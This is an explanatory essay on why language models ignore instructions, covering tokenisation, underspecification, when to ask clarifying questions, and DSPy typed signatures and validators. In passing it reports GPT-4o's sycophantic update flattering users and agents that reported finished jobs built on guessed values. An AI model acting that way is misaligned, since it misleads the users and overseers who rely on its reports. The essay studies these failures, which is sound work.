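# Communicating intent to language models: prompts, typed interfaces and why instructions are ignored

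## How a request reaches a model and where it can fail

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People use these models to summarise documents, write code, fill in forms and operate other software. They mostly write out what they want, which may take one sentence in a chat window or several pages of rules that a company places before every conversation. The output often fails to meet part of the request. For example, a summary may be too long, a forbidden name may appear, or a rating may use the wrong scale.

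Some of these failures occur because the request left something out or was badly worded, but others occur even when the request is clear. The usual advice, to write a better prompt, helps mainly with the first group. Engineers have also built other ways to state a task, such as output schemas and signatures (declarations of a task's named inputs and outputs), and how much each helps depends on where the failure arises. To judge which failures better specification and better interfaces can fix, one needs to know roughly what happens between a person's request and the first word of the reply.

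### From text to tokens and back

Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule of 75 English words per 100 tokens. A capital letter or a leading space can change how a word splits, and two models may split the same sentence differently, so a 50-word limit doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens.

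The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token or the output reaches a length limit. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The model cannot delete a word it has already produced. Reasoning models partly get around this by drafting and correcting in intermediate text before they start the visible answer.

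The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the instructions and any material to work on. Chat applications divide it into messages with roles. The application's developer writes the system prompt, which comes first and is normally hidden from the user. The user's messages follow, and the model's earlier replies have the assistant role. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, compares the developer's message to a function in a programming language and the user's message to its arguments, and says the developer's message takes priority.

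The model, though, receives a developer's rule, a user's question and a pasted document as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channels for these roles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a short script joins the messages, placing special markers at the start and end of each. The script ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The markers affect how the model treats each message because it was trained to respond to them.

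Training also makes a model answer requests in the first place. A base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, continues whatever it receives. In Lambert's example, it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning applies the same next-token training to requests paired with good answers, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Developers then usually add training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour, and more recently training on tasks whose results a program can check. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that people preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and that the tuned models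 followed explicit constraints more reliably. Such tuning makes a compliant answer more likely, but it does not add a separate component that checks the finished answer against the request.

### One request and its parts

Suppose a manager pastes a two-page account of a payment outage into a chat window and writes above it: "Summarise this incident report for a finance director in at most 50 words, name no customer, and rate severity." This ordinary request mixes quite different kinds of requirements.

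Some of the manager's requirements are verifiable constraints, which a short program can check without judgement. The length limit is the simplest, because the program only has to count words. Checking the ban on customer names requires a list of customers. The severity rating becomes verifiable only once somebody fixes the permitted ratings, such as low, medium, high and critical, because the manager's wording would also allow "7 out of 10".

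Whether the summary suits a finance director is a matter of judgement. It should probably mention money and leave out server names, but two sensible readers could disagree about a draft, so a person or another model has to decide. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction following by using programs to check format constraints and a language model to judge instructions about things like tone and audience. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its model judge with two human experts and found agreement of 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.94. Judged scores are therefore usable, but less reliable than something a program can check, such as a word count.

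A response can meet both kinds of requirement and get the facts wrong. A 48-word summary with no customer names and a proper rating may still give the wrong cause of the outage, so Purpura and colleagues measure compliance separately from success at the underlying task.

Programs that check answers also make mistakes. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, audited an earlier version of her benchmark and found problems with about 10% of the failures it had recorded. Most of these came from notes that models had added to good answers. A model would write an essay without the letter j, then add a note saying it had avoided the letter j, and the program would mark the answer as a failure because of the note. To prevent this, she asked models to put their answers inside tags and scored only the text within them. In the manager's case, however,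 the program should check the note too, because a summary that ends "Note: I have left out Northgate Ltd" has named the customer.

Compliance with some instructions can't be verified from the output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually, which leaves no trace in the text it produces. If the manager had added "read the whole report first", a good fifty-word answer would not show whether the model had done so.

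### Four places to go wrong

The manager's request goes through four steps: what the manager wants, what the prompt contains, how the model processes the prompt, and what the model then writes. A fault at any step can spoil the summary, and each step needs a different repair.

**What the person wants.** The manager receives a summary that meets every stated requirement, forwards it, and learns that the director wanted to know whether to set money aside for refunds. The manager had not worked out what the summary was for, and could do so perhaps by asking the director or looking at a draft. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) describes why it is hard to turn an intention into a prompt. Users may not know what a model can do, how to phrase what they need, what output to expect, or how to evaluate it. Better models have not eliminated the problem, and *Reflections and New Directions for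 Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as a core design challenge.

**What the prompt contains.** Now suppose the manager does know that the rating must be low, medium, high or critical, because the company's risk register uses those words, but writes only "rate severity". The model answers "7 out of 10". This is underspecification, which means that the prompt leaves out a requirement its author has. The manager can fix this by naming the four ratings. Omissions do more harm when the model is an agent, which acts through tools such as a browser or a payment service. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes an instruction that an agent could have met by paying, rejecting the demand, notifying the user or asking for confirmation. The agent interpreted it as an order to pay overdue tickets.

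**How the model reads it.** In another example from the same paper, a user tells an agent to "request $30", and the agent proposes to call a tool that transfers money away from the user. The instruction was clear enough, so more detail about the user's wishes would add little. A clearer description of the tools or a confirmation step before money moves might help.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides controlled evidence that wording affects compliance even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers asked models short questions with an exact word count for the answer, and changed only the sentence that stated the count. Across nine models, answers had the right length 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", but 36.7% of the time with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The second sentence may be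 less clear, but the researchers checked clarity for a different pair of wordings. All five human annotators understood both the plain version and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, yet compliance across eleven models was 12.2 points lower with the "no length other than" wording. Writing a given number of words is equally hard under either wording, so the difference must come from how the model interprets the instruction.

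A developer can reword an instruction that fails, but it is hard to give a rule for how. When Zhan and colleagues tested instructions phrased as "avoid", these did badly for word counts but did best for strictly formatted data. A developer therefore has to try different wordings on the specific model and constraint.

**What the model writes.** Sometimes a model restates a requirement correctly and then breaks it. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a model occasionally stated a correct interpretation of a question about a database, then wrote a query that did something else, such as returning identifier fields nobody had asked for. In a case Vasileva reports, Claude 4.7 Opus was asked to write seven sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, so that the first matches the seventh, the second matches the sixth, and the third matches the fifth. The model drafted sentences,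 counted the words, caught errors and revised, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one word. Explaining palindromes to it again would be pointless, but a validator, code that checks a finished output and accepts or rejects it, could at least catch the error and send the answer back.

Llama 3.1 405B passed the same test by writing four sentences, then repeating the first three in reverse order. If whoever wrote the task wanted seven different sentences, this answer fails too, but the fault lies in the prompt, which didn't specify that. The scoring program reported only Claude's failure.

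Showing how common the gap between reading and writing is takes more than one or two cases. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) looked for it in five Qwen3 models, using the verifiable constraints of IFEval, a 2023 benchmark. For constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting, he measured how closely the model's reasoning text related to the rule. This had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the final answer obeyed the rule. He used a small model built for ranking search results, which can detect whether the reasoning brought up the rule but not whether the reasoning about it was good. The result is therefore consistent with a gap in execution, but some of the reasoning may also have been poor.

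Failures in reading the prompt and failures in writing the answer are the hardest to tell apart from the output alone. If a summary exceeds its limit and runs to 62 words, the model may have given the limit too little weight against the rest of the prompt, or it may have lost count while writing. Asking the model to restate the requirements before it answers gives some evidence of which happened, as does running the request again with the limit phrased differently.

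### Two ways to count failures

Claims about how well models follow instructions rest on one of two figures, which can differ widely. The manager's request, with the permitted ratings filled in, has four constraints: length, names, rating, and suitability for the reader. Testing five summaries against all four takes 20 checks. Suppose 15 pass.

The per-instruction rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers satisfy, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint, and it depends on how the five failures are spread across the summaries. If each summary breaks one constraint, the all-pass rate is 0%. If one summary breaks all four constraints and another breaks one, the other three satisfy everything and the rate is 60%. If each constraint had a 75% chance of passing regardless of the others, the expected all-pass rate would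 be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%.

In symbols, let s_ij be 1 if answer i satisfies constraint j and 0 otherwise, for m answers with k constraints each:

- per-instruction rate = (1/mk) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij
- all-pass rate = (1/m) Σ_i Π_j s_ij

The product in the second line is what makes it strict, since a single 0 wipes out the whole answer.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on whether the score counts individual constraints or whole requests. On Vasileva's requests, which carry between one and twelve constraints, Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4% of individual constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1%. But Gemini satisfied every constraint on 39.4% of requests, compared with 12.4% for Llama, because its failures were concentrated in fewer answers.

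The manager needs the all-pass rate, because a summary that meets three requirements but names a customer cannot go out. Someone diagnosing a failure needs the per-instruction rate, broken down by constraint. The names for these measures vary between papers. Xu and colleagues report an all-pass rate of 48.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models on their verifiable tasks, and call it the task-level pass rate. Senthil Kumar calls the same measure prompt-level accuracy. Purpura and colleagues use nearly the same name for the average share of constraints that each answer meets, so with ten constraints per prompt a model could score 90% on their measure without producing one fully compliant answer.

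## What plain-language prompts leave out

The manager's request for a summary of the payment outage leaves the model several things to decide. "Name no customer" is ambiguous because it could mean leaving out company names or leaving out anything that would identify a customer, such as "our largest client in Leeds". "Rate severity" has a plain meaning but is underspecified because it omits the risk register's four ratings. The manager had not thought about refunds at all.

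Better wording can resolve an ambiguity or add a missing detail, but it cannot express a preference that the prompt's writer has not yet formed. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes that software teams very rarely know all their requirements at the start, and that discovering them, mostly through user feedback, is often one of the goals of development.

Whether a request is underspecified also depends on what the model can see. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* calls a request underspecified when it and its context together do not determine which actions the user wants. By that definition, "rate severity" is underspecified unless the agent has the risk register open. Even text that researchers wrote to test models can be ambiguous. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites an earlier project, SpecFix,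 which found ambiguity worth repairing in 43.58% of the task descriptions in coding benchmarks.

### Whether plain language can specify software

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against instructing machines in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s. High-level programming languages had been an improvement, he wrote, because many slips now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. Enthusiasts for natural language wanted the machine to take on still more of the work. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can add work for both the person and the machine rather than only shift it from one to the other. Formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense, whereas ordinary language makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense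 of which is not obvious".

He also suspected that machines programmed in our native languages would be as hard to build as to use, but engineers have since built them. His point about hidden errors has held up better. A compiler rejects a misspelled variable, but a language model given a prompt with a missing requirement still returns a fluent answer. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested whether such gaps show up as inconsistencies when a model writes several programs for the same task. On underspecified coding tasks, inconsistency rose 2.79 times on average, so a developer who compared the programs would often notice that something was missing. On a large fraction of tasks, though, the programs all followed a single interpretation, so comparing them would not reveal the gap. Formal notation can also hide a mistaken requirement, because a program that computes the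 mean will compile even if the customer wanted the median.

Brooker answered Dijkstra in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025). He grants that natural language is ambiguous, and points to a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a protocol for getting several computers to agree, that came from an ambiguous prose description. But he argues that almost all programs start out in natural language. Customers say loosely what they want, and developers fill the gaps with common sense and with questions, such as whether "daily average" means the mean or the median. Brooker sees these exchanges as the way people arrive at a specification, while critics imagine a single translation from a messy request to a perfect program and count every further exchange as a failure. Where exactness matters, as in security or legal compliance, he expects developers to keep using formal notation,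 or to have software restate a policy precisely so that its owner can check it.

Brooker's account of ordinary practice is hard to dispute. *The Specification Spectrum* similarly observes that developers rarely read the code of the libraries they install, and rely on a sparse README, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions. But Brooker's argument applies to language models only if they ask about ambiguities, as a developer would when unsure which kind of average a customer wants. If a model picks the mean without saying so, the customer receives a working program and has no reason to continue the conversation. Brooker concedes that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong. His case therefore depends on how often models ask clarifying questions, which researchers have now measured.

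In *The New Code* (2025), a conference talk, Sean Grove of OpenAI observes that developers who generate code from prompts save the code and throw away the prompt. He compares this to shredding source code and carefully storing the compiled binary. He calls code a "lossy projection" of intent, because a reader has to infer from it why it was written that way. Grove would instead keep a written specification and let models generate code, documentation and tutorials from it. His example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. He admits that some nuances are very hard to put into unambiguous words, so each clause of the Model Spec has an identifier that leads to a file of difficult test prompts for it.

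The Model Spec already contained a section against sycophancy when an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, flatter its users to an extreme degree. People could therefore call the behaviour a bug instead of wondering whether OpenAI had intended it, and the company withdrew the update. However, the specification had not prevented the release. Grove's comparison with compilers is also imperfect, because a compiler follows fixed rules for turning source code into a program, while a model fills the gaps in a specification anew on every run. Anyone who keeps only the specification loses what the model added.

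Developers can write down what a prompt leaves out, but this makes the specification longer. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, calls it a misconception that specification documents are simpler than the code they should produce. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) says that a moderate amount of specification gives the lowest total cost for most work with coding agents. That means enough structure to constrain the work, enough examples to make the intent concrete, and enough automatic checks that review does not become guesswork. Grove's test prompts are checks of this kind. Developers can leave more out when the model is better at guessing what is missing.

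### What models do with unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured this on three tasks that a company might build a product around: explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions. They assembled 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each task. For example, a trip adviser should mention visa rules, and a product description should contain no Markdown formatting. Some requirements came from existing prompts, some from GPT-4o's suggestions about what could go wrong, and some from mistakes in the output of smaller models. Human annotators helped select the important ones.

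Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. They then checked every answer against all 20, using short programs or a model judge that agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time. This let them compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers counted as guessing it. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a short summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it might affect the planned activities. They also guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts. Developers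 seem to write many requirements for things that models do anyway, and fewer for the special cases that models miss. Only 14.3% of the requirements from existing prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so when the prompt or the model changes. When the researchers changed which other requirements a prompt contained, accuracy on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as on stated ones. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 70B. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. A developer who had not written that requirement down would probably have had no test for it.

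Writing every requirement into the prompt also caused problems. The models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted. Asking for an explanation that a near-beginner could follow made the models up to 41.1% less likely to describe error handling or dependencies. Accuracy also fell where the researchers saw no obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples. The figures have changed with newer models.

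Models usually did worse on a requirement when the prompt left it out, so the result favours omitting only what the model already does without being told. Yang and colleagues tried this by having a program search for the best subset of the 19 requirements to state. They scored the answers on all 19, stated or not. Average accuracy rose by 3.8% while the prompts shrank by 41 to 45%. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. For trip advice it rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%.

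Saying less occasionally helps with code as well. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a failing program from a task description and a passing one from a less specific version. These cases were selected because the program improved, so they show that extra detail can get in the way, but they don't justify removing it as a general policy.

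Yang and colleagues used models that are now old, and requirements that are plausible but may differ from what a particular developer wants. The pattern recurred when they added health advice and lesson planning, though models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements on those tasks. It also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later reasoning model.

Choosing what to state presupposes that the developer knows the requirements, and reading a few outputs is a poor way to find them. The researchers give a formula for how many outputs someone must inspect to notice a missing requirement with probability s:

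N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it when it applies, and n is the chance that the reader notices a violation. Suppose the manager's company runs the summary prompt on every incident report, and one report in five involves a regulator whom the summary should mention. If the model omits the regulator half the time and the reader always notices, the reader must check 29 summaries to have a 95% chance of discovering the problem. If the reader notices only half of the omissions, the number rises to 59.

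It is quicker to get the missing information from the user. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that the drop in performance from underspecified prompts can barely be reduced without information from the user. The researchers' system worked out a list of what users should mention for each kind of task. Prompts that followed the list improved performance by an average of 15% to 82%, depending on the benchmark. When models used the same lists to ask for what was missing, the share of problems they solved in a set of incomplete programming problems rose by 33 points.

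### When a question beats a guess

Questions cost time, so a model that asked about every gap would be tiresome to use. A simple comparison shows when asking is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the model's guess is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost to the user of reading and answering a question. If the answer would remove all doubt, the model should ask when

c < p × L

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model picks the wrong severity scale, a mistake the manager would spot and fix in a minute. Answering a question would take the manager half a minute. A guess therefore takes 0.3 minutes of the manager's time on average and a question takes 0.5, so the model should guess. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that "our largest client in Leeds" counts as naming a customer, and that revealing the client would lead to ten hours of apologies and paperwork. Guessing would then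 take 30 minutes on average, so the model should ask the half-minute question, even though the guess would be right 95% of the time.

An answer may also only lower the chance of error from p to q, in which case asking is worthwhile when c < (p − q) × L. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more about what you need?" may barely lower it. This is a weakness of telling models to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. They propose training that rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking something useful.

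People seem to weigh roughly the same things when deciding whether to ask for clarification. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 participants scenarios where a mistake would hardly matter, such as fetching a pot from one of several closed cabinets, or where it would, such as breaking down one of several doors with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there were two options instead of one, but only 4.5 points more likely when a mistake would be serious. In another experiment, participants chose how a bartender should respond when a customer asks what drinks there are. With a short menu and no hint of the customer's taste, they tended to list everything; with a long menu, they were more inclined to ask. A model can likewise cover both readings of a prompt when doing so takes only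 a few words.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that compares asking the user a question with acting at once. It lists several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates the user's answers under each hypothesis, and estimates how much better its action would be after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange.

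REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences on household tasks, such as cooking an omelette for someone who avoids dairy milk, when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct its answer afterwards, because a correction gives much the same information as a reply to a clarifying question. These experiments used simulated users, and real people may answer less helpfully or lose patience sooner.

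### How often models ask

Language models often answer when they should ask for clarification, refuse or defer. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2026) tested four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, on 400 prompts written to call for one of those responses because they were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Each model was tested with and without an instruction to clarify. Depending on the model, between 58.0% and 98.8% of responses supplied substantive content. The instruction lowered that share only for GPT-4.1-mini.

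Gupta first reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a string of refusals on ambiguous prompts. He withdrew that finding after a revised analysis, in which he gave each prompt its own session and repeated the runs three times. The refusals had occurred because he originally gave the model the prompts one after another in a single thread. Over-compliance was still pervasive in the revised analysis, but every prompt called for something other than a direct answer, so the rates don't measure how often models overreach in everyday use.

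*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulated 35 services, such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe, and gave agents tasks that require a fact only the user knows. In one example, a woman asks her agent to reply to her husband's email and arrange a different time for dinner, but none of her connected services records which time she prefers. The researchers instructed the agents to search the services first and to ask for any information they could not find there "instead of guessing". They ran twelve models on 100 such tasks, using five harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), three times each.

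Of the resulting 18,000 attempts, 29.5% ended without any reply from the simulated user. Only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. The successes without a reply usually occurred because a default choice happened to match or the services contained a hint. In 99 of 100 sampled attempts without a reply, the agent had made no substantive request.

GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7%. Models that consulted the user did not always ask for the missing information. In a review of 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5, 22 asked for it, while some of the others reported a finished job based on a guessed value. The *MultiVerse* tasks are harder than typical ones because the annotators built them around gaps that a strong model had mishandled. Still, these agents were explicitly told to ask and often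 ran on current models, so neither a missing instruction nor an outdated model explains most of the failures to ask.

Conflicting instructions may partly explain why models ask so few questions. The OpenClaw harness tells models to come back "with answers, not questions". On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw made more than 150 tool calls looking for a fact that only the user had. In a plain harness, it asked the user for the fact and got it. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini in an ordinary agent. The model asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low. They suggest that it used the extra tokens to compose a better answer.

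Agents that ask more questions do not always get better results. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. On a set of software engineering tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 91% within three tries with the tool, 22 points more than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79.0% without asking and gained nothing from the tool. On simulated office work, Gemini 3 Pro used the tool in only 18% of trials, but its gain per question was the highest of any model on any benchmark.

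OpenAI now faces the opposite complaint. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask when more input could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. The guide gives developers wording that tells the model to infer the user's intent and lean towards action unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. In the cost comparison, a reversible step has a small L. But an agent that leans towards action may well send an email proposing the wrong dinner time, because the email destroys nothing and the exception doesn't cover it.

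OpenAI also suggests having the model do all the work it already has authority to do before it asks anything, so that the user approves a concrete result. The manager would then see a draft summary together with the question about the client in Leeds. The draft might also prompt the manager to think of refunds, which a question about customer names would not.

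## Describing a task with typed inputs and outputs

Suppose the manager has settled the question about the client in Leeds and decided that the finance director should hear about refunds. The model needs these decisions for this incident report and every later one. The manager could add a sentence or two to the instructions. A developer might instead break the request into named parts and give each part a type that specifies its allowed values, such as any text, a whole number, or one of four words. A program can then check part of the answer before anyone reads it.

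### Khattab's argument about specification

Omar Khattab, the MIT computer scientist who created the programming framework DSPy, argues for this approach in *How Foundation Models Evolved* (2026), an interview on The a16z Show podcast. He expects models to keep improving but thinks getting people to express what they want is the harder problem. "Nobody wants intelligence, period," he says. In his view, people want a particular system, such as a tool for doctors, that behaves reliably and that they can inspect and change.

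His host, Martin Casado, offered a counterexample. Someone could ask in one sentence for an online multiplayer version of Core War, an old hacker game in which programs try to destroy each other, and then wait for a model good enough to build it. Khattab had no objection if the sentence contained everything the person wanted, but he thinks a sentence like that will never be enough for most products, especially ones that don't exist yet. Casado suggested three explanations: people may not know what they want, may want too much to fit into a few words, or may want things that conflict. Khattab agreed with all three.

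According to Khattab, people need code, ordinary language and data to express their intent in full. Code keeps the parts of a system separate, and a condition written in code always applies, whereas a model may make exceptions to an instruction such as "if you see this, do that". Ordinary language covers things that nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a good search query. Data, in the form of sample inputs and a metric that scores the outputs, covers the many rare cases, which differ from one model to the next. In the manager's company, code could alert the legal department whenever a report rates an outage as critical, and a sentence could describe what the finance director cares about. Fifty old reports with a scoring rule could reveal rare cases, such as an outage that runs across two financial years.

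Khattab accepts that many applications don't need all three. He also criticises developers who write a vague program and hope the data will convey what they meant, because someone who knows what they want should say so.

Better models may make much of this structure unnecessary. Casado asked whether Khattab ever wished for a typed interface to his graduate students, and if not, why anyone would want one for a sufficiently good model. Khattab compared this to asking whether he wished his chairs looked like tables. He needs both conversation and programs, because sometimes he wants to talk something over and sometimes he wants software that does the same thing every time. He concedes that stronger models will simplify many of the problems people now write programs for, but expects that people will then want more complicated things.

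Anthropic has practical evidence that stronger models need fewer rules. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar describes how the company deleted most of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newest models. One old rule was to write almost no comments in code, which was wrong for some files. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

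A capable model can work out from a file how many comments it should have, but not which four words a risk register uses if it has never seen the register. However good the model is, a database that stores the rating also needs it in the same field every time. The case for dropping structure therefore holds for guidance a model can infer from context, but not for private facts or output that other software has to read. Khattab overstates his case when he says of building with models that "it's not a problem of capabilities", since Claude 4.7 Opus fully understood Vasileva's request for palindromic sentence lengths and still got two pairs wrong. He also offers no evidence in the interview that intent needs exactly three forms. A coding agent can write the alert to the legal department from an English sentence, although somebody still has to check and maintain the code.

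Shihipar still recommends some structure. Developers used to show a model examples of how to call a tool, but he reports that examples now confine the newest models to a narrow range of options. He advises designing more expressive parameters instead. In Claude Code's to-do list tool, for example, each item has a status of `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed`. Listing those three values hints at how to use the tool, and one instruction adds that only one item should be in progress. The advice is plausible, but Shihipar gives no measurements for it, and his one figure concerns the shorter system prompt.

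### From signature to prompt

DSPy is a Python library that implements Khattab's ideas, and its home page reports more than 7.5 million downloads a month. The library's central element is the signature, which declares a task by its named, typed inputs and outputs plus a short instruction. Khattab describes the signature as a more mature form of the prompt.

With the missing details filled in, the manager's request reads as follows in prose: "Summarise this incident report for a finance director in at most 50 words. Name no customer, mention any refunds the company may owe, and rate severity as low, medium, high or critical." A developer could write the same task as a signature:

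```python
class SummariseIncident(dspy.Signature):
    """Summarise the incident report for a finance director.
    Name no customer. Mention any refunds the company may owe."""

    report: str = dspy.InputField(desc="written account of an outage")
    summary: str = dspy.OutputField(desc="at most 50 words")
    severity: Literal["low", "medium", "high", "critical"] = dspy.OutputField()
```

The text in triple quotation marks is the instruction. The lines below it define one input, `report`, and two outputs, `summary` and `severity`. The type `str` allows any text, while `Literal` lists the only permitted values. Each field can also have a plain-language description. For simple tasks, the developer can write just `"report -> summary, severity"`, and DSPy supplies a generic instruction to produce the outputs from the inputs.

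The model reads the field names, so they can affect its output as well as label the data. DSPy's *Signatures in depth* notes that fields appear in the prompt in the order the developer declares them, so reordering them changes the prompt. In this signature, the model writes the summary first and can use it when choosing the rating.

To run a signature, the developer passes it to a module, which determines how to call the model. `Predict` requests the outputs directly, `ChainOfThought` adds a field for reasoning before them, and `ReAct` lets the model use tools. The developer can swap one module for another without rewriting the task, and can call several from an ordinary Python program with conditions and loops. Khattab wants to confine the fuzzy parts to the signatures and keep everything around them as exact as any other code. DSPy's prompt optimisers can rewrite a signature's instruction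 to raise a score, but they don't change the field names or descriptions.

An adapter turns the signature into messages. DSPy's default adapter, ChatAdapter, starts the system prompt with a list of the fields, which for this signature would look roughly like this:

```
Your input fields are:
1. `report` (str): written account of an outage
Your output fields are:
1. `summary` (str): at most 50 words
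2. `severity` (Literal['low', 'medium', 'high', 'critical']):
```

A template with a header line for each field comes next, followed by the instruction, which is introduced as the objective. The user's message contains the report and a reminder of which fields to write in what order. DSPy's developers added the reminder because a model can stop following the format in a long conversation.

So the model still receives a text prompt. The words "at most 50 words" reach it much as they did in the manager's paragraph, and nothing in the prompt forces it to follow them. The signature mostly affects what happens to the reply.

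### Reading the answer back

ChatAdapter searches the reply for the header lines and splits it into fields. It ignores anything before the first header or after the closing marker. If the model adds "Note: I have left out Northgate Ltd" after the closing marker, the director won't see the note, but would see it if the model put it in the summary field.

The adapter then converts each piece of text to its declared type. According to DSPy's *Adapters*, the adapter matches an enumerated value, such as the severity rating, against the permitted values. For numbers, lists and nested records, it first tries to repair errors in the JSON, a common text notation for structured data, then passes the result to Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against types. It passes plain text through unchecked.

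If a field is missing or has the wrong type, ChatAdapter retries with a second adapter, which requests the same fields as JSON. If the model's provider supports constrained decoding, the second adapter also uses it to block invalid tokens as the model writes. The retry doesn't include the failed answer or the error message. If the retry also fails, the program receives an error.

With the signature above, a rating of "7 out of 10" would trigger a second attempt, but a 62-word summary would not, because `summary` is plain text. The developer can attach a limit such as Pydantic's `max_length` to the field, but this only adds the limit to the prompt, because the parser checks only the declared type. For text, `max_length` also counts characters rather than words.

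DSPy checks inputs less strictly than outputs. In an example from its *Writing a class-based signature*, a program that writes haiku takes one of four seasons as input. When the caller supplies "fall" instead of "autumn", DSPy only logs a warning.

### What types can express

To make the parser enforce the word limit, the developer needs a refinement type, which is an ordinary type with a condition attached. In mathematical notation, the type of a short summary is

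{ s : text | words(s) ≤ 50 }

which means all texts s whose word count is at most 50. In Python, the developer can wrap the text in a small class with a validator:

```python
class ShortText(BaseModel):
    text: str

    @field_validator("text")
    @classmethod
    def at_most_50_words(cls, value):
        if len(value.split()) > 50:
            raise ValueError("more than 50 words")
        return value
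```

Once the signature declares `summary: ShortText`, a 62-word summary counts as a parsing failure. The condition can be anything a program can check. It could limit a list of affected systems to three entries, or require that a to-do list have at most one item in progress, a rule that Claude Code states only as an instruction.

The model doesn't receive the validator's code, so the field's description has to state the limit. If someone lowers the validator's limit to 40 words without updating the description, the model will write 50-word summaries that follow the description but fail validation.

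The table shows where each of the manager's requirements ends up. The first three have moved from the text into types.

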